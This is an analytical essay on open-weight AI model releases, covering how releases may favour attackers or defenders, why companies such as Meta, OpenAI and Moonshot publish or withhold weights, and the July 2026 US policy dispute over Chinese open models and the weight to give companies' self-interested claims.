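Suppose attackers and defenders get a model on the same day, and attackers need two months to exploit a weakness. If the weakness is in software, the company patches it in three weeks, and most computers install the patch automatically, then most users are safe before the first attack. If the weakness is a lack of immunity to a new virus and a vaccine takes a year, people are exposed for ten months.

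There are exceptions on both sides. *Cybersecurity AI* notes that hospitals, for instance, can be slow to install patches. Some biological defences, such as checks on DNA orders, work before an outbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers, but leaves open the wider question of how to steer AI towards defence. AISI warns against generalising from its cyber results to other abilities. For the same reason, Hugging Face's experience cannot be used to predict what would happen with pathogens.

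A general-purpose model may be good at both software and biology, and releasing its weights normally releases both abilities. A release that helps maintainers patch programs could therefore also help someone make a pathogen. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI company, on models with separate modules that a developer could withhold. Until this works reliably on large models, a developer must consider the danger in biology along with the benefits to cybersecurity.

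Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model helps attackers or defenders more. Such tests can measure what the model can do, but not how quickly hospitals will install patches or factories will produce a vaccine, so a developer would also need evidence about those defences.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The industry letter compares open weights with open-source software, which it says has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation makes a similar case in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, in response to an Anthropic executive's claim that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Gilbert said that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in open models, but that this also lets people fix them.

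In the dispute over GPT-2, people on both sides compared releasing a model to disclosing a software flaw. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students who built their own version of GPT-2 thought OpenAI was waiting too long. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month.

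Shevlane and Dafoe think these customs suit software because patches are usually quick to make and easy to install. They also cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software with military secrets. Outside programmers can improve published code, but outsiders can do little to improve a minefield, so an army gains little from publishing a map of one.

The comparison with open-source software works fairly well for flaws that harm a model's own users. If an open model often writes insecure code, its users will want this corrected, and outsiders can help by finding the problem and training a better version. But a programmer can often trace a software flaw to a few lines and rewrite them, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. The usual correction is more training, which may change other behaviour too. Users who don't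 install the new version keep the flaw, as with ordinary software that doesn't update itself.

The comparison with software updates fails when a model helps criminals. Someone who keeps an outdated web browser mainly endangers themselves, so they have a reason to update it. A fraudster has no reason to replace a helpful model with one that refuses. Even a perfect fix to the model wouldn't protect the fraudster's victims, so defenders would have to change something else, such as how banks confirm a customer's identity.

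Studying a released model may help defenders detect the text it generates. For example, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect such articles. When used as a detector, Grover was good at detecting articles it had generated. But when the researchers discarded the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many new examples. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way, so defenders would have to keep retraining it.

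## What companies gain from releasing weights and from withholding them

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something that may have cost millions of dollars to train, but it can still gain more than it loses. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) listed some reasons AI companies invest in open-weight releases, including their brand, recruiting, and developers who build on the company's technology and help improve it.

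Companies have also published open-source software to share development costs, influence industry standards or undercut a rival's product, according to studies reviewed in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024). The paper also examines 43 AI software projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation, using the companies' proposals and blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. The companies' incentives included attracting outside contributors, spending less on development and influencing standards. However, individual developers had often pushed for the donation, and such developers tend to care more about their interests, values and technical needs than about profit. A release can therefore benefit a company even if it didn't start as a business plan.

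### Selling more of a complement

Free models raise demand for the products and services used with them, but whether a company gains by releasing a model depends on how much it earns from those products and services and how much it loses in model sales.

Suppose ten million people each pay $20 a year for access to AI models, for total sales of $200 million. A platform firm has a fifth of those sales, or $40 million. It also sells a complement that earns it $10 a year from each of the ten million users, whichever company's models they use, which brings in another $100 million.

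The firm then releases the weights of a good model. Models become free, and the number of users rises to 25 million. The firm loses its $40 million in model sales, but the complement earns $250 million, which is $150 million more than before. The firm is $110 million better off.

A competitor that also had a fifth of the sales but has no complement loses $40 million, which was its whole income. The platform firm could lose money too if it had more model sales to give up or earned less from the complement:

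| Firm (invented figures) | Lost model sales | Extra income from the complement | Result of the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform firm with a fifth of model sales | $40 million | $150 million | Gains $110 million |
| Firm with a fifth of model sales and no complement | $40 million | None | Loses $40 million |
| Platform firm with all the model sales | $200 million | $150 million | Loses $50 million |
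| Platform firm with a fifth of model sales that earns only $2.50 per user from the complement | $40 million | $37.5 million | Loses $2.5 million |

The example is simpler than a real market. Users of free weights still pay for computing, and a developer can keep some income by hosting its own open model, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3. The firm also saves the cost of serving the customers it loses, so its profit falls by less than $40 million. Most importantly, the example assumes nobody else would have released a similar model. If a rival was about to do so, the platform firm would have lost its sales and gained the extra complement income anyway, so its own release would change little.

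Companies other than the developer often sell the complements to an open model, such as the computers or cloud services that run it. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights. According to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), Meta worked with Apple so that the model would run on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers. Apple earns money if people buy those computers to run the model. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Google and Amazon also offer the model through their cloud services.

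Meta's complement is mainly advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Cheap models could increase that income if, for example, small shops used them to make more advertisements and bought space on Instagram. But Meta can put a free assistant in its apps without publishing any weights. It did this in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model that already ran the Meta AI app and would soon reach WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Advertising is therefore a stronger reason for Meta to want cheap AI than to release weights.

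For the French developer Mistral, the complement could be services for businesses. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told CNN in a report carried by KEYT that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models, which they can use to build cybersecurity defences for their own needs. A bank that does this may pay for help installing and adapting the model. Stock has an interest in describing strong demand, but in a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years. The survey doesn't show how much of that use would earn money for the developers.

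### Setting a standard

If many outsiders build on a company's technology, the company can use their work without adapting it first. One example is PyTorch, a software library Meta created for building AI models. Osborne quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling shareholders in 2023 that its popularity had "been very valuable for us", because Meta could easily use outside research and inventions built with PyTorch. A leaked Google memo from the same year urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us".

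A model is harder to make into a standard than a software library. A team that changes libraries may have to rewrite much of its code, but changing models can be as simple as editing one line and testing the results. Lee and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face which found that users move from model to model as each new one outperforms the last. r/LocalLLaMA, the forum Lee's team studied, was named after Meta's model but became a place to discuss every open model people can run themselves.

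Some users have reason to stay with a model, because a company that has fine-tuned Llama on its own documents would have to repeat that work to switch to Qwen. But the software that runs models is more likely to remain a standard than the models are, so a developer gains most from releasing weights if it also controls some of that software.

### Improvements by outsiders

Meta's leaders have been open about this motive. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said that "openness isn't altruism" and that Meta expected better products and faster innovation. After Llama 3's release, Zuckerberg also said that Meta was not being altruistic and that more users would help make Llama better.

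Outsiders improve the technology around open models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA shared datasets, tests and programs for running models. Lee and colleagues cite research on open models that made models faster to run and cheaper to fine-tune. The developer can adopt these methods without paying for the research.

Model weights are harder for outsiders to improve than open-source software. Meta can check a correction to PyTorch and add it, but if someone fine-tunes Llama to write better Portuguese, Meta will usually have to retrain its own version using that person's training data or method.

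Even for software, more openness doesn't always increase total contributions. Osborne describes a study by Yue and Nagle of PyTorch after Meta transferred control of it to the Linux Foundation. Contributions from Meta fell significantly, those from chip makers rose, and those from users such as app developers and cloud providers stayed the same. Overall activity didn't increase. Meta may still have gained, because other companies now did some of the work it would otherwise have paid for. But PyTorch was already open source, so the study shows the effect of giving up control rather than of a first release.

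The chip makers had their own reason to contribute, since they sell more chips if PyTorch runs well on them. They may have been more willing to invest in it once Meta was no longer in charge. A developer that wants this kind of help may therefore have to give up some influence over its technology.

### Weakening a leader's prices

A company with few paying customers loses little by giving away a model, and the release may force a market leader that sells something similar to cut its prices or offer something better. Moonshot had few paying customers when it switched to open weights, because its closed Kimi model had attracted little interest.

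A challenger that hurts a leader by releasing a model gains only if it wins some of the leader's customers, pays less for the AI services it buys, or leaves the leader with less money to spend on its next model. Other challengers get the same advantages without releasing a model themselves, so each would prefer that someone else did it.

Foster uses the term "strategic market openness" for why developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish large models, and links this motive to the intense competition for global leadership in AI. This is an outsider's interpretation that draws on theories about how leading firms manage the companies that depend on them. It is a better fit for firms trying to catch up than for those already ahead.

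So far, open models don't seem to have taken much revenue from the leaders, which still received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. The leaders might have earned more without that competition, but nobody has measured how much.

Financial markets offer some indirect evidence. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. He tracked yields on US government bonds (the returns investors get for lending to the government) from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. He found no meaningful difference between open models from Chinese developers and those from elsewhere.

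This result suggests that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but it doesn't show which companies gain, because bond yields depend on expectations about the whole economy. One of Björkegren's possible explanations is that businesses borrow more to invest after an open release. If they invest in computers to run open models, companies that sell such complements would benefit. Another of Björkegren's explanations is that investors expect the gains from open models to go to different people. The release dates might also have coincided with other events that moved yields.

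Share prices would be more direct evidence of what companies gain. Björkegren found signs that shares of US technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than around closed ones, as we would expect if open models threatened the leaders' profits. But the results were too noisy for him to be confident in them.

### Recruiting and reputation

Engineers can try an open model before they apply for a job, and those who already know the developer's tools need less training. Researchers may also prefer an employer that lets others see and use their work. OpenAI included recruiting and brand in its list, and Osborne's review found both motives in earlier research on open-source software.

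Meta's experience suggests that releasing weights has limits as a recruiting tool. By 2025 it had published Llama models for two years, yet it still hired leading AI staff with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Meta新AI模型传「闭源」* (2025), which relays a report by Bloomberg. The high pay shows that a reputation for openness was not enough to attract these people. Release may still have helped, since without Llama Meta might have had to pay even more or might have failed to hire some of them.

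A company can also lose attention when it stops releasing weights. ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp* quotes Rob May, who runs the AI startup Neurometric, saying in 2026 that the AI community "largely ignores Meta at this point". May attributed this largely to the limited access to Meta's Muse Spark. But open weights only let developers try a model and don't ensure that they will like it. Llama 4 had open weights and had already disappointed developers in April 2025.

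Open washing, or claiming a reputation for openness without giving up much, can backfire. Osborne recounts that when Meta called Llama 2 "open source", the head of the Open Source Initiative publicly rejected the label.

### Lighter duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them, but Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of these requirements. Their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators can ask for, or information for companies that build the models into their products. They still need a policy for following copyright law and must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

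The exemption has two important limits:

- **The licence.** It must let people freely use, change and share the model, and the weights must be public. A model with special conditions for large resellers, such as Kimi K3, would probably not qualify.
- **The model's risk.** TechCentral.ie explains that a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks on a large scale from the most capable models, has to meet all the requirements whatever its licence.

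The exemption is therefore most useful to a small developer that publishes a modest model and has few lawyers. A large developer saves relatively little, and its best models are most likely to count as having systemic risk. TechCentral.ie links the exemption to Meta's decision to open some models and keep others closed, but quotes nobody at Meta giving this as a reason.

### What a company gains by keeping weights private

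A company that withholds its weights can charge for access, since customers have to use its service or a partner's. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its API in 2020, it said one reason was that the income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. It also said that hosted access made it easier to respond to misuse, and later worked with Microsoft to stop government-backed hackers from using its models.

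Hosted access also lets the developer learn from its customers. Suppose an accounting firm asks a hosted model to check a thousand invoices and corrects 80 of the answers. If the contract allows it, the developer can study those corrections, improve the next model and see that accountants will pay for this service. When the firm runs an open model on its own computers, the developer sees none of this. It may still learn from users who publish their results, but most businesses keep records like these private.

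A developer that controls access to its model has more power over its customers. It can raise prices, retire an old model or offer a discount to people who also buy its other products. Customers may leave, but they can't keep the model, and they may need to change any software they built around it.

Thomas Randall, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told ABP Live that Meta needed its own reliable proprietary model because other providers' models would keep changing. This is a good reason for Meta to train a model, but it doesn't by itself justify withholding the weights. Meta also owned Llama and could keep using it no matter how many people downloaded it.

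Withholding weights also gives rivals less to work with. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that a Meta team used Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen while training a new model in 2025. If so, three companies' open releases helped a competitor develop a model it was expected to keep closed. A rival can also learn from a hosted model by collecting its answers, but the provider can limit the number of answers or close the rival's account.

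#### Why developers may release older models

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay from Meta, Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy new ideas within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If so, a model's weights are worth much more to its developer at first than later.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model earns $30 million a month for six months, then only $2 million a month once rivals catch up. If its developer publishes the weights on the first day, it risks up to $180 million in sales over those six months. If it waits until rivals have caught up, it risks only $2 million a month and can still gain users, recruits and outside improvements.

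A developer can also keep its best model private and publish a smaller one. But the smaller model can't be too weak, because people won't build on it if a competitor's free one is much better. Strong open models from China therefore pressure American developers to publish better models than they otherwise would.

### Meta: from Llama to Muse

Meta had little income from model access to lose when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, as Zuckerberg pointed out in his letter. Llama models also reached a large audience, with nearly 350 million downloads according to a 2024 Meta announcement that Björkegren cites.

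Meta's strategy changed after developers criticised Llama 4 in April 2025. Two months later it agreed to buy roughly half of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and made Scale's chief, Alexandr Wang, its own head of AI. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released for safety reasons. But he told investors that Meta's thinking hadn't really changed, because it had never published everything.

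By December, according to Bloomberg's sources, Meta was focusing on models it could make money from and might keep its next one closed. The sources said that Wang supported closed models and that managers had told some staff to stop discussing open source and Llama in public while the company reconsidered its investment.

| Date | Release | Reason Meta gave | Commercial reason that would also fit |
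|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, open | Benefits for developers, Meta and the world | Little income from model access to lose |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, closed | Safety, especially biological risks | Earning back the cost of AI |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, open | Spreading power and supporting American leadership | Regaining developers' attention |
| October 2026 | Wonder models, closed, and Muse Spark Open | Security and performance | Keeping a lead while attracting users with another model |

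In June 2026, Wang explained why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights. In Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he says that Meta has many ways to reduce risks when it offers a model in a product, but that reducing them is much harder with an open model. Meta's internal tests had raised concerns during development, including about biological risks.

Observers also saw a financial motive. Meta expected to invest between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI, compared with $72.2 billion in 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* comments that this spending must eventually start to pay for itself. Willison's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that Meta began offering the model through an API in July 2026. Because Meta was now selling access to models itself, it had more to lose from publishing them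 than in 2024.

The order of events doesn't show which motive mattered more. Bloomberg reported Meta's turn towards profitable models four months before Muse Spark came out, which might suggest that Meta had decided to close the model for commercial reasons. But Wang said the alarms came early in training, so Meta may already have known about the risks when Bloomberg published its report.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that AI should be in everyone's hands and that the United States should lead in open models. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model.

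Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and reassure investors that it could still compete. Meta's shares rose nearly 3% before the market opened that day. The rise fits Fortune's explanation but is weak evidence for it, since share prices often move that much and Meta made several announcements at once.

In October, Meta kept its new Wonder models closed, and three days later it released Muse Spark Open. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed this, although Chinese companies are among Meta's main competitors in open models. Meta seems to have accepted that rivals would benefit from this model, but it kept its best one closed.

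Developers disliked Llama 4, which made another open release less attractive to Meta. Meta was also spending far more on AI and began to sell access to its models, which gave it more reason to keep a successful model to itself. Advertising alone can't explain why Meta published Llama but closed Muse Spark, because the company depended on advertising both times. Nor can the hope of outside improvements, which didn't disappear in 2025.

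Safety could also explain the pattern, because Meta's most capable models are likely to be both its most dangerous and its most valuable. Other cases could help distinguish the two motives. Safety would be the better explanation if Meta withheld an old model that no longer earned money but could still help someone make a pathogen, while a commercial motive would be more likely if it withheld a harmless model that sold well.

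### OpenAI: from hosted models to gpt-oss

OpenAI has changed course in similar ways, although it depends more on selling access. After publishing GPT-2 in full, it kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access instead. Björkegren notes that some observers linked the industry's growing secrecy to models becoming economically useful. OpenAI acknowledged that money was part of the reason, so the disagreement is about how much money mattered compared with safety.

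OpenAI never entirely stopped publishing weights. By 2024, it had released CLIP, which connects images with text, and Whisper, which turns speech into text. It had also published Triton, a tool for programming the chips that run AI. None of these could replace the language models behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI could attract outside developers without giving away its main product.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its worst-case tests help explain why it thought the release was acceptable, but not why it wanted to release the models. Some likely reasons appear in OpenAI's 2024 comment, where it praised the benefits of open models and said the best American AI ecosystem would include both open and hosted ones. However, OpenAI wrote the comment more than a year before releasing gpt-oss and was describing the industry in general.

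By then, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others offered capable models for download. Businesses that needed to keep their data on their own computers could use those models, and OpenAI couldn't win such customers with hosted access alone. The release also threatened OpenAI's sales less than it would have a few years earlier, because customers who wanted free weights already had good alternatives.

gpt-oss was also not OpenAI's best model. In the same month, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 with hosted access only. A law firm could use gpt-oss for confidential files and still pay for GPT-5 for harder work. In that case, the free model might even bring OpenAI a new paying customer.

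There is little evidence that gpt-oss brought OpenAI large gains. Dunivin's figures show that few scientists used it, so it didn't become a standard in research. Business users might have been more interested, and OpenAI may have benefited in ways that outsiders can't see, such as receiving more job applications.

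## Whether a company's interest counts against its argument

Many people arguing about open weights work for companies that would gain or lose money from the policies they discuss. In July 2026, during a dispute in the US over Chinese open-weight models, critics accused companies on both sides of presenting their business interests as concern for the public.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Trump administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions if so, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) that he also raised the possibility of adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a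 US trade blacklist, or making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

Startups objected first. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 of them wrote to two senior officials on 22 July to oppose an outright ban, arguing that it could weaken startups and give the AI giants a monopoly.

On 24 July, Microsoft published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signers asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, help startups and researchers get computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models, and they did not mention China.

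The 25 original signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. The investment firm Foundation Capital reports in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that OpenAI and Google added their names on the Saturday. By 3 August there were more than 270 signers, including Amazon and SpaceX.

Anthropic didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims about safety, including whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Instead of a ban, he wanted three measures:

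- tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

### What the US government did

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) explains that, by mid-October, the US government had not banned Chinese open models from the commercial market or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Members of Congress had proposed narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would make the Defense Department exclude models from at least ten Chinese developers, along with any models derived from those models. If the section became law, an American company that fine-tuned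 Kimi K3 could lose its military customers. Neither proposal had become law.

The administration's testing plan treated open models more leniently than Amodei had asked for. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) reports that under a framework discussed with companies on 4 August, developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for tests before release. American open-weight models were exempt, though Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

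Other proposals would promote American open models:

- In September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. It aims to increase the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media.
- Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade. AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Those that accepted it would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests.
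- In November, two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, says that one of its main recommendations was to build up an American alternative.

The strongest restriction concerned chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some of these data centres need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December, members of Congress were still trying to add further chip controls to the defence bill.

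Both sides therefore got part of what they wanted. The signers avoided a general ban, and Amodei got tighter chip controls but not mandatory tests. This doesn't show that either side persuaded the government. The chip rule, for example, followed news reports that officials had failed to stop smuggling and the use of overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

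### The accusations against each side

Huxiu's article argues that the signers were defending their own interests, not China's. Many American startups rely on cheap open models and would have to pay more for closed ones if the government cut off the Chinese supply. Chip makers and hosting companies also sell more when models are free. Zhou notes that Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models and was also among the first 25 signers. The House committees examined the use of Chinese open models at three companies, including DoorDash, which signed later.

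Huxiu also found that the list of signers made support look slightly broader than it was. One signer, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group that the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator helped found. Both firms also signed separately.

The letter doesn't discuss what its signers would earn. It implies that the public gains along with them, because competition between developers, chip makers and cloud companies lowers costs for everyone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the world needs both closed and open frontier models, so he wasn't asking the government to favour one kind. Supporters can add that Mozilla and the Linux Foundation signed the letter and don't sell chips or computing power, although technology companies fund much of the Linux Foundation's work.

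On the day the letter appeared, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leaders in closed models that had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown on open models. After OpenAI and Google signed, critics concentrated on Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

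Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and that in August 60% of American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A ban on cheap competitors could have made those shares more attractive.

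Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. He added that he had held the same concerns for years. The tests he proposed would apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

That reply doesn't fully answer the accusation, because Amodei's other two measures would also slow Anthropic's competitors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites unnamed insiders who said safeguards against distillation had already helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Anthropic could profit from such delays without a ban on open weights.

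### From "they profit" to "discount it"

The accusations against both sides rely on roughly the same inference:

1. The company would profit if people believed its claim.
2. A company that would profit from a claim may well make it even if it is false.
3. So the company's word is weak evidence that the claim is true.
4. So people should reject the claim.

The first premise is often true, but a large company can have interests on both sides. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's closed models and also rents out computers that run open ones. Outsiders would need to know how much it earns from each to tell which policy would suit it best.

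The second premise is reasonable, though its strength varies. A company is less likely to make a false claim if others will soon find out. Its founders may also have held their opinion before they had a financial interest in it. Someone who thinks that releasing weights is dangerous is more likely to start a company that sells access to closed models, and someone who believes in open software is more likely to start one that hosts open models.

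The third step follows if people have only the company's word. Suppose a laboratory with no financial interest in the results tests 1,000 models, 300 of which could help a beginner make a pathogen. It reports a danger for 270 of the 300 dangerous models and, by mistake, for 70 of the 700 harmless ones. Its reports of danger are correct 79% of the time. The table compares the laboratory with two companies that sell competing models and so benefit from calling these ones dangerous.

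| Who reports the danger (invented figures) | Correct reports | False reports | Chance that a report is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no financial interest | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Company that often exaggerates | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Company that reports dangerous and harmless models equally often | 270 | 630 | 30% |

Even the last company's warnings don't lower the probability that a model is dangerous, which stays at the 30% it was before any warning. A warning would be evidence against the danger only if the company warned about harmless models more often than dangerous ones, and a profit motive alone gives it no reason to do that.

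The fourth step therefore fails. A self-interested claim may deserve little trust, but that doesn't make it false. Logicians call this mistake a circumstantial *ad hominem*, which means rejecting a claim because of the speaker's circumstances.

A company's interest counts even less against an argument that others can check. If Nvidia argues that competition between hosts lowers prices, anyone can compare prices for models with many hosts and models with few, and the result doesn't depend on who made the argument.

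Motive is still useful for deciding what to check. A company can mislead people with true statements by leaving out inconvenient ones, so it makes sense to look for what it hasn't mentioned. The signers describe what defenders gain from open models but not how much attackers gain. Amodei's main example is biology, where defence is slow, and he doesn't discuss software that updates itself within weeks. Both omissions suit the companies, and finding the missing evidence would correct them.

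### Three claims from the dispute

#### A claim outsiders can check

Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it makes a crackdown seem more urgent.

Outsiders can measure the gap themselves. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, also found a gap of a few months in its cyber tests. Anthropic's interest is therefore no reason to doubt the size of the gap.

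The institute didn't test whether distillation was the reason the gap was so small. Chinese developers may also have caught up through better designs or more computing power, so this part of Amodei's claim needs other evidence.

#### A claim that rests on private tests

The Business Times reports that Anthropic said in September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. According to Zhou, Anthropic later said that its system for detecting such campaigns had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

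Outsiders can't repeat the test behind that rate, because only Anthropic has the full records. The rate also doesn't show how many of the banned accounts were innocent. If a rate of 0.1% applies to each account and Anthropic checks ten million honest ones, it would wrongly flag 10,000, which could be a large share of the bans. If it checks only 100,000 honest accounts, it would wrongly flag 100.

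Here Anthropic's interest is a good reason for caution. The company benefits if officials believe that its rivals copied its models, and nobody else can easily correct an exaggeration. Moonshot's denial deserves the same caution. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, but outsiders can't see all of its training data, and an admission could have exposed the company to sanctions.

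Some evidence doesn't depend on either company's public statements. Anthropic acknowledged that its countermeasures cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers. A company is less likely to accept these drawbacks if it doesn't believe its own findings. However, it could be mistaken, or might accept them to hold back a rival. The Business Times reports that the safeguards slowed Moonshot. If so, Moonshot had probably been using other companies' outputs in some way, but this doesn't show that K3's improvements came from them.

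An independent auditor could settle more of the question by examining a random sample of the flagged accounts, including some that Anthropic decided not to ban. The auditor could keep customers' data confidential and publish only the error rates.

#### A claim against the company's interest

Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic would probably have earned more under such a ban, so he had a financial reason to say the opposite.

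People usually trust statements like this more, for the same reason that they distrust self-serving ones. A company that wanted a ban for commercial reasons would be unlikely to publish an argument against it, so the statement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wasn't seeking this ban. It isn't conclusive, since Anthropic also had a reason to calm developers who were angry that it hadn't signed the letter.

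The signers also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Companies that profit from open models had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate these problems, though admitting them may have made the rest of the letter more persuasive.

A statement against interest can still be wrong or incomplete. Amodei's argument is convincing about criminals, who could download the weights whatever the law required of businesses. But it doesn't address the House committees' concern that relying on Chinese models might harm American companies. Uren finds the committees' evidence for specific security risks vague and notes that DoorDash treats such models' outputs as untrusted, but Amodei's argument still doesn't answer worries about hidden flaws in the models.

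### Companies that don't fit the simple account

The simplest explanation of the dispute is that companies support open weights if they sell products that complement them and oppose them if they sell hosted models. On 24 July, this seemed to explain who had signed. Huxiu's article said the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was probably no coincidence, since the signers wanted customers to use cheaper models for work that didn't need the best ones.

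Within two days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, although both still earned money from hosted models. Other interests can explain this. Both companies also publish open-weight models, and Google rents out computers on which customers can run them. Signing didn't oblige either company to release anything, and it spared them the criticism that Anthropic received. They may also have agreed with the letter. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had welcomed it before his company signed, saying he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary models.

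These explanations are plausible, but they make the original accusation less informative. If wanting to sell hosted models explains why OpenAI didn't sign on Friday, and concern for its reputation explains why it signed on Saturday, then self-interest could have explained either choice. Someone who explains a company's decisions this way can't learn from them whether the company was sincere.

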